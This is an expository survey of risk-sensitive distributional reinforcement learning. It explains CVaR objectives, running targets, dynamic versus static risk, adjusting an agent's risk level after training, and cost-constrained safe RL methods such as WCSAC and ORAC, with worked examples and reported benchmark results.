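In the coin task, suppose the target starts at 0. After a reward of −10, the target becomes 10. Taking the 4 would leave a shortfall of 6, while gambling would leave 10 or 0, an average of 5, so the agent gambles. After a reward of −2, the target becomes 2. Taking the 4 would leave no shortfall, while gambling would leave an average of 1, so the agent takes the 4. The shortfall averages 2.5 over both branches, and subtracting 2.5/0.5 from the starting target of 0 gives −5. The same calculation gives −6 for a starting target of −6 and −7 for a starting target of 4. The best CVaR is the highest value over all starting targets.

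If we describe the agent's attitude to risk by a target instead of a fixed α, and update the target as rewards arrive, the plan stays optimal at every step and the agent has no reason to abandon it. Bäuerle and Ott therefore caution that time consistency has several meanings.

In the numerical example, a gambler starts with 5 units, plays five games with an 80% chance of winning each, and decides how much to bet each time. At α = 0.877, the best policy is to bet everything in every game, which leaves the gambler with either 0 or 160. At α = 0.025, the best policy is never to bet. At α = 0.508, the best policy had a CVaR of 12.31 in 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 0 for betting everything and 5 for never betting.

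The method takes a lot of computation, because the target is a continuous number that greatly enlarges the state space, and testing each starting target means solving a whole decision problem. The search can also stall, because the best achievable figure does not always rise smoothly towards its peak as the starting target changes. Lim and Malik describe a shortcut that alternates between finding the best policy for the current target and resetting the target to the α-quantile of that policy's total. This shortcut can fail in the coin task. If the agent starts by always taking the 4, the 0.5-quantile of its total is −6. With that target, the 4 leaves no shortfall after the bad coin and the gamble leaves 2 on average, so the agent takes the 4 again. The target stays at −6, and the agent never finds the plan that scores −5.

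### A cheaper repair

Lim and Malik wanted to keep standard distributional learning, with one return distribution for each state and action. Their agent tracks the target only while it acts:

1. In the first state, choose the action with the highest CVaR and set the target to the α-quantile of its distribution.
2. After each reward, subtract the reward from the target and divide by γ.
3. In each later state, choose the action whose learned distribution has the smallest average shortfall below the target.

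Training uses the same rule to pick the next action for each target distribution, so the agent stores the running target with every step of experience.

This fixes the problem in the task with the late choice. The 0.2-quantile of the total under the better policy is 1, so the target is still 1 when the agent reaches the choice. The sure payment leaves a shortfall of 0.99 and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.3, so the agent gambles.

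The guarantee covers only cases where a unique best policy depends only on the current state. In those cases, an agent that already had that policy's return distributions would follow the policy, but Lim and Malik left open whether learning converges to those distributions. If the best behaviour later in the episode depends on the target, a single stored distribution per state and action can't be right for every target, though Lim and Malik report that their method still found the best policies in some simple tasks of this kind. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises the lack of a convergence proof and the restriction to CVaR. It also points out that the target comes from the learned distribution, so errors in one affect the other. It proposes a different algorithm, TQL, with a convergence result for all kinds of risk measure, and reports that TQL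 performs better than Lim and Malik's method.

Lim and Malik's simplest experiment shows that choosing by CVaR at each step can make an agent too cautious over the whole episode. The agent makes three choices in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Good and bad luck partly cancel over three draws, so the riskier reward is the better choice in every state once α exceeds about 0.63. If the last choice is judged alone, the safer reward is better up to about 0.83. Between those levels, the step-by-step agent is too cautious. The new method had a higher CVaR at every level they tested.

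They also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices for ten large American companies, and tested the agents on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The new method did better across the range of α, and by the most at low α. But the real-price test used only ten 100-day stretches for each stock, so it provides little evidence about how the method performs in rare market crashes.

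On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25, the new method had the best CVaR overall across three training runs. The step-by-step method did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the mean and CVaR, whereas Dabney and colleagues had found that it did better on the mean. The two tests differ in training length and in what they measure. Lim and Malik used discounted returns, which depend mostly on the early part of the game. They warn that longer training could change the outcome.

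### Which objectives can planning handle?

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* removes the compromise by learning a separate distribution for every combination of state, action and running total (the "stock"). The stock starts at minus the target and grows with each reward, so a final stock of zero or more means the agent has met its target. The planning method repeatedly updates the distributions and, at each state and stock, picks the action that maximizes the designer's objective.

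For this to work, the objective has to meet certain conditions. The main one concerns mixtures. If one set of distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. CVaR doesn't meet this condition, as the coin task shows. After −10, taking the 4 gives the total a CVaR of −6, while gambling gives it −10. After −2, both plans take the 4 and score 2. The plan that always takes the 4 is at least as good in each branch, yet its overall CVaR is −6, while the other plan's is −5. Average shortfall meets the condition because it is an average, so the method optimises the shortfall and then searches for the starting stock that gives the highest CVaR.

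If the task uses discounting, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse how the objective ranks return distributions. If the task also has no fixed end, the known guarantees require that a small change in the distribution cause only a proportionally small change in the objective. Without this limit, an agent can wait forever and collect nothing. For example, an agent might maximize only the probability of a positive return and have the choice of taking a reward of 1 now or waiting. A discounted reward is still positive, so waiting one more step never seems to lower that probability.

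| Objective | Fixed end, no discounting | Fixed end, discounting | No fixed end, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR, through a target | yes | yes | yes |
| Average distance from a target | yes | yes | yes |
| Average squared distance from a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a set margin | yes | no guarantee | no guarantee |

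When episodes have a fixed end and rewards aren't discounted, the method can optimise the average of any utility function of the total reward. Earlier work had shown that only linear and exponential utilities were possible without the stock. The stock also allows some objectives that are not averages of a utility, such as treating every nonzero chance of missing the target as equally unacceptable. No choice of rewards can turn that rule into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the method can't train an agent to match an arbitrary distribution, such as a return of 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

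These guarantees assume exact planning. DηN, a version of QR-DQN whose network also receives the stock, applies the idea with learning and was tested on four-by-four grids. One grid had a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 next to cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. At low α the agent went to the safe exit, and as α rose it chose the risky exit more often. In another test, the agent had to produce a specified return. It averaged 6.95 when the target was 7 and −1.85 when the target was −2. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various specified scores.

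The grid tests also exposed a weakness of targets. The agent sometimes ended with a return of zero, a poor result at any α. Errors in its estimates could make every action appear to meet the target, and the agent then chose at random. Each wasted step divided the remaining target by γ, raising it until no available return could meet it. A bold version of the agent also chose at random once its best possible result was out of reach, because it then rated all actions as equally good.

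### Caring about more than one tail

A CVaR agent with a target is indifferent between returns above it. With a target of 2, for example, a sure 4 and a sure 100 after the good coin both leave a shortfall of zero. Spectral risk measures can avoid this by combining CVaRs at several levels, which is the same as averaging all the quantiles with weights that never increase from the worst to the best. A designer might give half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 0.5. In the coin task, the best plan is then still to gamble only after −10, which scores ½ × (−1.5) + ½ × (−5) = −3.25. If the mean has more than two-thirds of the weight, gambling after both results is better.

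Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, developed an algorithm, QR-SRM, that optimises such measures for the total return. It replaces the single target with a function that has one threshold for each CVaR in the mixture:

$$h(z)=\sum_k w_k\left[q_k+\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\min(z-q_k,\,0)\right]$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight on CVaR at level α<sub>k</sub>, and *q*<sub>k</sub> is the current policy's quantile at that level. The algorithm computes *h* from the return distribution at the start of the episode, finds a policy that maximises the average of *h*, and repeats. The policy depends on the state, the discounted reward collected so far and the discount that now applies. The agent has already learned the return distribution, so it can calculate *h* directly, while an earlier method had to search for *h* with general-purpose optimisation.

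Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best possible value. The algorithm alternates like the shortcut for CVaR, so in the coin task it can also stay at −6 if it starts with the policy that always takes the 4. They report that the algorithm outperformed existing risk-neutral and risk-sensitive distributional agents in various settings.

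Moghimi and Ku also make static risk easier to interpret. They use the learned distributions to calculate which risk measure the agent is in effect using at each later point. In the coin task, for example, α changes from 0.5 to 1 after the loss of 10. They use this calculation only to explain a finished policy. Several earlier algorithms used it to search for policies, but Moghimi and Ku cite a 2023 proof by Hau and colleagues that such a search can miss the best policy.

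### Giving the agent feedback before the end

In Bäuerle and Ott's version of the problem, every reward is zero until the end, when the agent pays a penalty equal to its shortfall. In a long episode, it is then hard to learn which action caused the penalty. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the penalty over the episode by rewarding each reduction in the shortfall:

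$$\tilde r=\max(g,0)-\max(g-r,0)$$

In the coin task with a starting target of 0, losing 10 gives an immediate reward of −10. The gamble then gives +10 if won and 0 if lost, while taking the 4 gives +4. The gamble averages +5, so the agent correctly prefers it when it chooses. After a loss of 2, taking the 4 gives +2, because only the first 2 reduce the shortfall, while the gamble averages +1. The rewards add up to the final penalty apart from a constant, so the best policy stays the same. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives a general recipe for converting a utility into rewards, which leads to the same formula.

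The change also fixes a convergence problem. For tasks with no fixed end, the older update converges to the right answer only if the initial predictions belong to a narrow class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce in a neural network. Among bounded predictions, its only fixed point is zero everywhere, which makes all actions look equally good. Muni and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded predictions and has the correct values as its fixed point.

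Their algorithms still have to divide the continuous target into a grid, which introduces an error that they bound. The target never needs to exceed the largest possible return in size. With rewards of at most 1 in size and γ = 0.99, the grid must cover −100 to 100 at every state, but a single run finds policies for all risk levels. They report that the algorithms learned policies sensitive to CVaR and balanced performance and safety effectively.

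### The case for dynamic risk

Dynamic risk avoids running targets altogether. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derived planning equations for it. For CVaR, they take the form

$$D(x,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}D(X',a')\big]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the mean. The update is a contraction with factor γ, and there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state. The agent never departs from its plan, because each step's plan accounts for how the agent will evaluate risk at the next step. In the coin task, it takes the 4 after either result, as it planned from the start.

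The dynamic measure is convenient, but its caution compounds. Suppose an agent faces ten fair coin flips, each with a reward of 1 or −1. At α = 0.5, the dynamic measure values each flip at −1 and all ten at −10, the total from losing every flip, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The static CVaR of the total is about −2.5. Changing the risk measure doesn't prevent this. Mihatsch and Neuneier's cautious agent applies an expectile at every step, and at level 0.1 it would value the ten flips at −8, while the expectile of their total is about −2.8. A designer could choose a milder setting, but the right one would depend on the number of risky steps.

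Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic, as Lim and Malik point out. Suppose an agent loses 10 for certain half the time. The other half, it loses 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains 1,000. At α = 0.5, the second branch is worth 960, because even its worst half consists mostly of gains. Dynamic CVaR then counts only the worse branch, so it values the whole prospect at −10. But the worst half of the episode totals includes the 1,000 loss and averages about −20. Dynamic CVaR therefore isn't the average over a fixed share of the worst episodes, so it is hard for a designer to say how much protection a given α provides.

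Dynamic risk also requires its own learning rule, because the CVaR of an ordinary return distribution is not the nested value. *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin, 2023) develops a method for nested measures in tasks with finitely many states and actions. In that setting, a policy that chooses at random can do better than any that always takes the same action in a given state, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action may miss the best policy.

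## Can the risk attitude be changed after training?

In principle, a designer could change the risk attitude of an agent that has learned a full return distribution without training it further. An IQN agent can estimate any quantile of the return, so a designer could train it to choose actions by their mean return and later have it choose by the average of the worst tenth of returns. A robot's operator could make it more cautious in a crowded corridor than in an empty one. This method is exact when the agent makes a single choice, but it can fail in longer tasks because the learned distribution describes returns under one policy, and changing the risk setting changes the policy.

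### Where the predictions go wrong

Safe pays 5 and Risky pays 10 or −20, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that has learned both distributions can therefore rank the two actions correctly at any α without further training.

Now suppose the agent must first decide whether to take a guaranteed 4 and stop, or continue to the choice between Safe and Risky. A risk-neutral agent always chooses Risky there, so it learns that continuing returns 10 or −20. If the designer then sets α to 0.1, continuing appears to have a CVaR of −20, and the agent takes the 4. But with the new setting, it would have chosen Safe at the second step and received 5.

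The same error can make an agent too bold. In Lim and Malik's two-stage lottery, a risk-neutral agent always takes the second draw, so it learns a distribution with a CVaR of 0.55 at α = 0.2. If the designer then sets α to 0.2, the agent will turn down a guaranteed 0.5 to enter the lottery. But after losing the first draw, it will take a guaranteed 0.01 instead of drawing again, so the true CVaR of entering is 0.01.

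Training at the new setting corrects both predictions, but the agent still does not optimise the CVaR of the whole episode, because that requires a running target.

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) changed only the risk level, α. Their agent had to cross a gap in a field of lava while wind sometimes turned it off course. They computed its predictions for a light south wind, then tested levels of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the original wind, the agent never failed at any level. In light winds from two other directions, it failed in 22% and 34% of episodes at the best levels, and in 33% and 49% at the worst. The best α was 0.1 for one of these winds and 0.9 for the other, and the researchers conclude that users could not easily guess the right level. But each failure rate comes from only 100 episodes, and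 the failure rates of ten equally good policies would differ by about this much by chance.

### The Guarded Maze

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer test. In its Guarded Maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points that averages 32. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there. On average the agent loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points to the guard, which is less than it would lose to the extra steps on the long route, so the short route has the higher mean return. The long route has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

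The comparison includes QR-DQN and three policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly using the returns of whole episodes. Of these three, PG is risk-neutral, GCVaR is a standard method for maximising CVaR, and CeSoR is the researchers' own method.

| Agent | When it is cautious | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG | never | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN | never | 3 | −73 |
| QR-DQN | only when choosing actions after training | −32 | −39 |
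| QR-DQN | during and after training | −32 | −32 |
| GCVaR | during training | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | during training | 2 | −7 |

Changing the risk setting after training improved QR-DQN's CVaR from −73 to −39, which is still worse than the −32 scored by an agent that never reaches the goal and never meets the guard. Greenberg and colleagues describe QR-DQN's behaviour as noisy and apparently meaningless. They had warned that the learned CVaR of an action ignores how later actions change with the risk setting. A risk-neutral agent heads for the short route from most places, so its predictions for a first step towards the long route may still include the guard's penalty. The cautious agent would then have no good way to compare the routes.

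The table gives one figure per agent and no measure of how results varied between training runs, so the 7-point gap between the two cautious versions of QR-DQN is weak evidence for training with caution. CeSoR's lead over both is much larger.

### Why training with caution can also fail

Training at α = 0.05 removed the mismatch, but the QR-DQN agent still scored no better than one that did nothing. Greenberg and colleagues attribute this partly to "blindness to success", which they analyse mathematically for policy-gradient methods.

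GCVaR plays a batch of *N* episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α of them. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, that is 20 episodes. Its update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\,\nabla\ln\pi(\text{actions in episode }i)$$

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is an episode's return and *q* is the batch's α-quantile. The last factor is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. Because *R*<sub>i</sub> − *q* is never positive, the update makes the actions from the worst episodes less likely. An episode with a return of exactly *q* has no effect.

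Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short route and 10% by the long one. GCVaR learned to avoid the guard, and the share of episodes on the long route rose to as much as 50%. But those episodes never ranked among the worst 20, so GCVaR never learned from them. After about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all had a return of −32. The quantile was then also −32, so every term in the sum was zero and learning stopped.

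A larger batch doesn't help. If a fraction β of the policy's returns share the lowest value, and β is greater than α, the probability that the agent escapes within *n* updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

If a quarter of returns are tied, α is 0.05 and the batch size is 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in 70 million.

This proof does not cover QR-DQN, which updates its quantiles after good returns as well as bad ones. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the lowest quantiles respond only weakly to good returns, so a cautious agent can still miss a good strategy. This would slow learning without stopping it completely, and we can't tell from QR-DQN's score of −32 which of the two problems it had.

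CeSoR changes the training in two ways. It starts with α = 1, so the agent learns from all its episodes, then lowers α steadily to 0.05 over the first 80% of training. It also plays more episodes under the conditions that produce the worst returns, such as a guard who is often present and charges high fees. To correct for this, it gives those episodes less weight. If it raised the guard's frequency from 20% to 40%, for example, each episode with a guard would count half as much and each episode without one would count a third more.

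Neither change was enough alone. With only the falling α, the agent learned the short route first, and by the time α was low enough to make it avoid the guard, it had stopped trying the long route. With only the harder conditions, it had the same blindness as GCVaR. Starting GCVaR from a policy already trained with PG didn't help either, because that starting point only encouraged the short route. Further training with a new risk level is therefore not a reliable way to change an already trained agent's attitude to risk.

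In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic driver who sometimes brakes hard, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.01) by 28% compared with PG and GCVaR. The method needs some control over the training conditions, which a simulator can provide, and each run produces a policy for one level of α.

### Training at many risk levels

A designer who doesn't know which CVaR level the agent will need can train it at many levels. In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) trained an IQN agent to cross and merge at simulated intersections where parked obstacles hide some of the traffic. At the start of each training episode they drew α at random between 0 and 1, and the agent chose its actions by CVaR at that level.

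A separate safety layer checked every action against worst-case assumptions and replaced unsafe ones with an emergency manoeuvre. No policy had a collision, so the dial affected speed and comfort but not the number of crashes. The interference score below is the sum of the squared emergency jerks (sudden changes in acceleration) in each episode, averaged over episodes. In the noisy case, the measured distances and speeds of other vehicles contain errors.

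| Policy | Time, no noise | Interference, no noise | Time, noisy | Interference, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 s | 25.0 | 8.8 s | 43.1 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.7 s | 10.0 | 11.1 s | 25.5 |
| DQN | 20.0 s | 10.8 | 21.4 s | 14.2 |
| Fixed rules | 7.7 s | 83.6 | 7.8 s | 92.3 |

One network covered a useful range between slow and abrupt driving. The comparison is somewhat biased towards IQN, because Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of α and reported the best one for each measure.

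The risk level α was applied to the network's output. Unless a network also receives α as an input, it can predict only one return distribution for each state and action, and must use it at every risk level. Varying α during training then makes the predictions a compromise between many risk attitudes. This may reduce the mismatch between the predictions and the attitude chosen after training, but can't remove it.

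### Policies that take the risk level as an input

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) gives α to both the critic and the policy as an input. The critic's prediction *Z*<sub>τ</sub>(*s*, *a*) becomes *Z*<sub>τ</sub>(*s*, *a*; α), and the policy π(*a* | *s*) becomes π(*a* | *s*, α). The training target for a given α uses the next action the policy would take at the same α. The prediction at α = 0.25 therefore describes an agent that will continue to act at 0.25, and an operator can change α without making the predictions wrong, provided the networks have learned them well.

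The agent can also reuse stored experience with different values of α, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on α. Choi and colleagues drew a new α each time the agent trained on a stored step. With a narrow field of view, this version averaged 0.64 collisions per episode across four settings, compared with 0.95 for a version that kept the original α.

A simulated wheeled robot learned to follow waypoints around obstacles and was then tested for 500 episodes in 50 new environments. It had either a narrow forward view or a sparse view all around it, with only one in ten distance readings.

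| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Conditioned, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Conditioned, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| Conditioned, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

The conditioned agent mostly had fewer collisions at lower values of α. Results varied widely between episodes, so small differences mean little. At α = 0.25 with the narrow view, for example, the standard deviation was about three times the mean. Even at α = 1, where it is risk-neutral, the conditioned agent had fewer collisions than SAC, an ordinary agent that learns average returns, so caution can't explain the whole advantage.

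Choi and colleagues tested whether training one policy for many risk levels made it worse at each of them. For comparison, they trained separate agents for α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, using a version of DSAC with a quantile critic. The conditioned policy had fewer collisions than the separate agents in three of the four comparisons. On a real robot in an office, it had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75, while SAC had five, but each agent made only two runs.

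Legged robots give a more vivid picture of what the dial does. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal with PPO and a critic that predicts quantiles. They applied the Wang distortion to the quantiles and drew its setting at random during training, from strongly cautious to strongly bold. An operator then steered a simulated robot around an obstacle course:

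| Obstacle | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs with 25 cm steps | descended safely every time | fell in most attempts |
| Barrier 55 cm high | refused to climb | always tried and usually got over |
| Pit 85 cm deep | refused to enter | always entered and often crashed |

Neither setting suits the whole course. The cautious robot stayed safe partly by not following the operator's commands, so an operator who wanted it to cross the barrier had to change the setting. Schneider and colleagues also found that settings somewhat outside the training range gave stable but more extreme behaviour. When they trained their method without any distortion, its average return was 27.6, close to the 27.9 of ordinary PPO, so the distributional critic lowered performance only slightly. They also report risk-sensitive behaviour on the real robot when it climbed steps of different heights.

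In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, an operator can change the target for the whole episode by adjusting another input, the starting stock.

### Agents that set their own level

An operator may not know when a robot is in danger. Schubert and colleagues developed Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), which lowers α when the agent is in an unfamiliar state. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output in the states the agent visits. The second network makes small errors in familiar states and larger ones in new states. After scaling the squared error *u* by a running average, ARA sets

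$$\alpha=e^{-u}$$

An error of 0.1 gives α = 0.90, an error of 1 gives 0.37, and an error of 3 gives 0.05.

ARA adjusts α throughout training, so the agent's predictions come from experience with a changing risk level. In a task where a two-legged robot crosses random obstacles, ARA eventually failed about four times less often than a neutral agent and up to seven times less often than agents with a fixed α. But its average return was lower than that of the agents with α fixed at 0.5 and 0.75.

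Schubert and colleagues also varied a robot's mass and friction by up to 20% between episodes. For a four-legged robot, 0.25 was the best fixed level tested, and ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's. For a one-legged hopping robot, 0.75 was the best fixed level, and ARA only matched it. ARA therefore did well on both robots without a separate search for α, although its results depended on the formula that converts *u* into α.

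Caution in new states can also stop an agent from learning about them. When the four-legged robot's mass and friction stayed constant, the agent in some ARA runs remained cautious, explored little and performed poorly. ARA also relies on the learned distribution including the dangerous outcomes, so lowering α doesn't help an agent that has only seen Risky win.

### Changing the rewards as well

A return distribution also depends on the rewards used in training, so an agent normally has to learn new distributions for each new task. In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) avoid this by predicting where the agent will go instead of the rewards it will receive.

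The older successor representation stores the average share of discounted time that a policy will spend in each state. Multiplying each share by the state's reward, adding up the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the expected return, even for rewards that the agent never saw in training. The distributional successor measure instead describes the different futures that could occur and the probability of each. If *M* is the random set of shares for one future, the return from state *x* is

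$$Z(x)\overset{D}{=}\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim M(\cdot\,|\,x)}\big[r(X')\big]$$

Suppose γ = 0.9, and a robot's policy takes it through either a workshop or a garden, with equal probability. It spends 20% of its discounted time in whichever one it visits. If each step earns −1 in the workshop and 1 in the garden, the return is equally likely to be −2 or 2. If each step earns −1 in both, the return is always −2. The older representation stores a 10% share for each place. It gives the correct mean returns, 0 and −2, but can't show that only the first return is uncertain.

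The agent learns these futures from single steps, much as it learns returns:

$$M(\cdot\,|\,x)\overset{D}{=}(1-\gamma)\,\delta_x+\gamma\,M(\cdot\,|\,X')$$

The current state gets a share of 1 − γ, and the rest comes from the prediction for the next state. For a fixed policy, this update is a contraction with factor γ. In practice, the method uses a fixed number of equally likely generative models to represent the possible futures from each state. Each model samples states from one future.

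Wiltzer and colleagues tested the method on a windy two-dimensional world and a swinging pendulum. It predicted return distributions for new rewards much more accurately than simulating whole episodes with a learned single-step model, because that model's errors build up with each step. In the windy world, the method also correctly ranked two policies under two new reward functions, by both the mean and CVaR at α = 0.4. Under one of them, the policy with the higher mean had the lower CVaR.

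The formula requires each state to have a fixed reward. If a single state gave Risky's random reward of 10 or −20, the time spent there wouldn't determine the return. The tests were also small, and each learned measure describes only one fixed policy. This restriction to fixed policies avoids the mismatch, because an agent that compares complete policies and then follows the best one makes a one-off choice, for which the dial is exact. But the agent can only choose among the policies it already has. If none of them takes the long route around the guard, the agent won't take that route at any setting of α.

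## Does risk aversion make agents safer, and against which dangers?

Risk aversion can protect an agent from accidents that its learned distribution includes. In simulated navigation tasks, agents that limit harm in their worst episodes have had far fewer bad episodes than agents that limit only average harm. The protection is weaker in situations the agent has never met, because its predictions there may leave out the danger. Risk aversion gives no protection against harm that doesn't lower the reward, and can make such harm more likely.

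### Limiting the worst costs

Safety researchers often separate harm from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, and the designer sets a limit *d* on the total cost. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much reward to subtract for a collision.

The standard version limits the average cost, so an agent can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent has two chances to move, and each move adds 1 to both its reward and its cost. The limit is 1.95. An agent that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, but it exceeds the limit in the 81% of episodes where it moves twice.

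Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), limits the CVaR of the cost instead. High costs are the bad ones, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is now the average of the highest tenth. One critic predicts the average reward and a second, the safety critic, predicts the distribution of costs *C*. The agent learns to prefer actions with a high value of

$$Q_r(s,a)-\kappa\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[C(s,a)\big]$$

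In WCSAC, the safety weight κ rises during training while the CVaR of the safety cost is above the limit *d* and falls while it is below. Suppose *d* is 15. A short route has a reward of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of a safety cost of 100, while a long route has a reward of 6 and always has a safety cost of 12. The short route's average cost is 10, so an agent that limits the average takes it. But the short route's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, so κ rises, and once it passes about 0.045 the long route scores higher. WCSAC actually applies the limit to the CVaR of the cost still to come from each state the agent visits, which is not quite the same as the CVaR for the whole episode.

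The first version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a bell curve, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is simply the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each step in that area added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 15.

| Agent | What it limits | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
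| SAC | nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC | CVaR at α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC | CVaR at α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC | CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its average safety cost within the limit, but almost all of that cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Its average cost in those episodes was more than twice that of SAC, which does not account for safety, in its own worst tenth. WCSAC at α = 0.1 cut this worst-tenth cost by 90% but lowered return somewhat. WCSAC's mildest setting had lower cost and higher return than SAC-Lagrangian, although each agent had only three training runs.

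### What caution costs

On harder tasks, the bell-curve approximation fails and caution reduces performance more. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compared a safety critic that assumes a bell curve with one based on IQN. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a goal among several hazards. In CarButton, a simulated car must press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. The safety limit was 25 in both tasks.

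| Agent | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost, worst half | CarButton return | CarButton cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.9 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 247.1 |
| Bell curve, α = 1 | 23.1 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 80.9 |
| Bell curve, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| IQN, α = 1 | 15.5 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 32.3 |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

Only the IQN agent at α = 0.5 kept the worst half of its episodes within the cost limit. It earned about two-thirds less return than SAC in PointGoal and 97% less in CarButton. The IQN agent that limited only the average cost earned almost as little in CarButton, so most of the loss there comes from having a cost limit at all.

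With the bell curve, κ settled at a low value while the real costs were still far above the limit. Yang and colleagues infer that the algorithm misclassified an unsafe policy as safe. The costs in these tasks did not follow a bell curve. A simpler game isolates that problem by having some spies retire early, which gives the total costs two peaks. The IQN agent met its limit at every α in this game, while the bell-curve agent exceeded it more and more as α fell below 0.7.

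*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), an earlier method, defends its Gaussian critic on the grounds that it makes CVaR quick to compute and that its thin tails matter little when losses are bounded. But Risky's losses are bounded too, and a Gaussian critic still made its CVaR look far too good.

Caution can also stop an agent from finding the safe solution. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested WCSAC on a version of the Guarded Maze, the task at which cautious QR-DQN had failed. The short route has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long route always has a cost of 4. The CVaR at α = 0.05 must not exceed 5, so only the long route is acceptable. In some runs WCSAC took neither route, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring it.

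Their method, ORAC, trains several safety critics and explores as if the true cost were at the low end of their predictions. For each quantile, it averages the critics' predictions and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. If two critics predict worst-case costs of 4 and 8 for the long route, the average is 6, which is over the limit. Subtracting twice the standard deviation gives 2, so the agent tries the route and learns its real cost. This optimism affects only exploration, and the policy still learns by WCSAC's cautious rule.

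| Chance of a guard | WCSAC finds the long route | ORAC finds the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| 10% | 3 of 10 runs | 8 of 10 runs |

WCSAC did worse when the guard was rarer. McCarthy and colleagues also gave both agents some help by placing a small bonus on the way to the long route.

They then ran both methods on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, using a newer way to estimate risk. In PointGoal1, ORAC at α = 0.5 had a return of 34.2 and a worst-half cost of 8.9, compared with 35.1 and 25.4 for SAC-Lagrangian. Caution therefore reduced the return by only about 3%. However, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 15.5, so it exceeded even its own limit. In PointButton1, which also has moving obstacles, ORAC at α = 0.25 had a return 23% below SAC-Lagrangian's and still slightly exceeded its limit.

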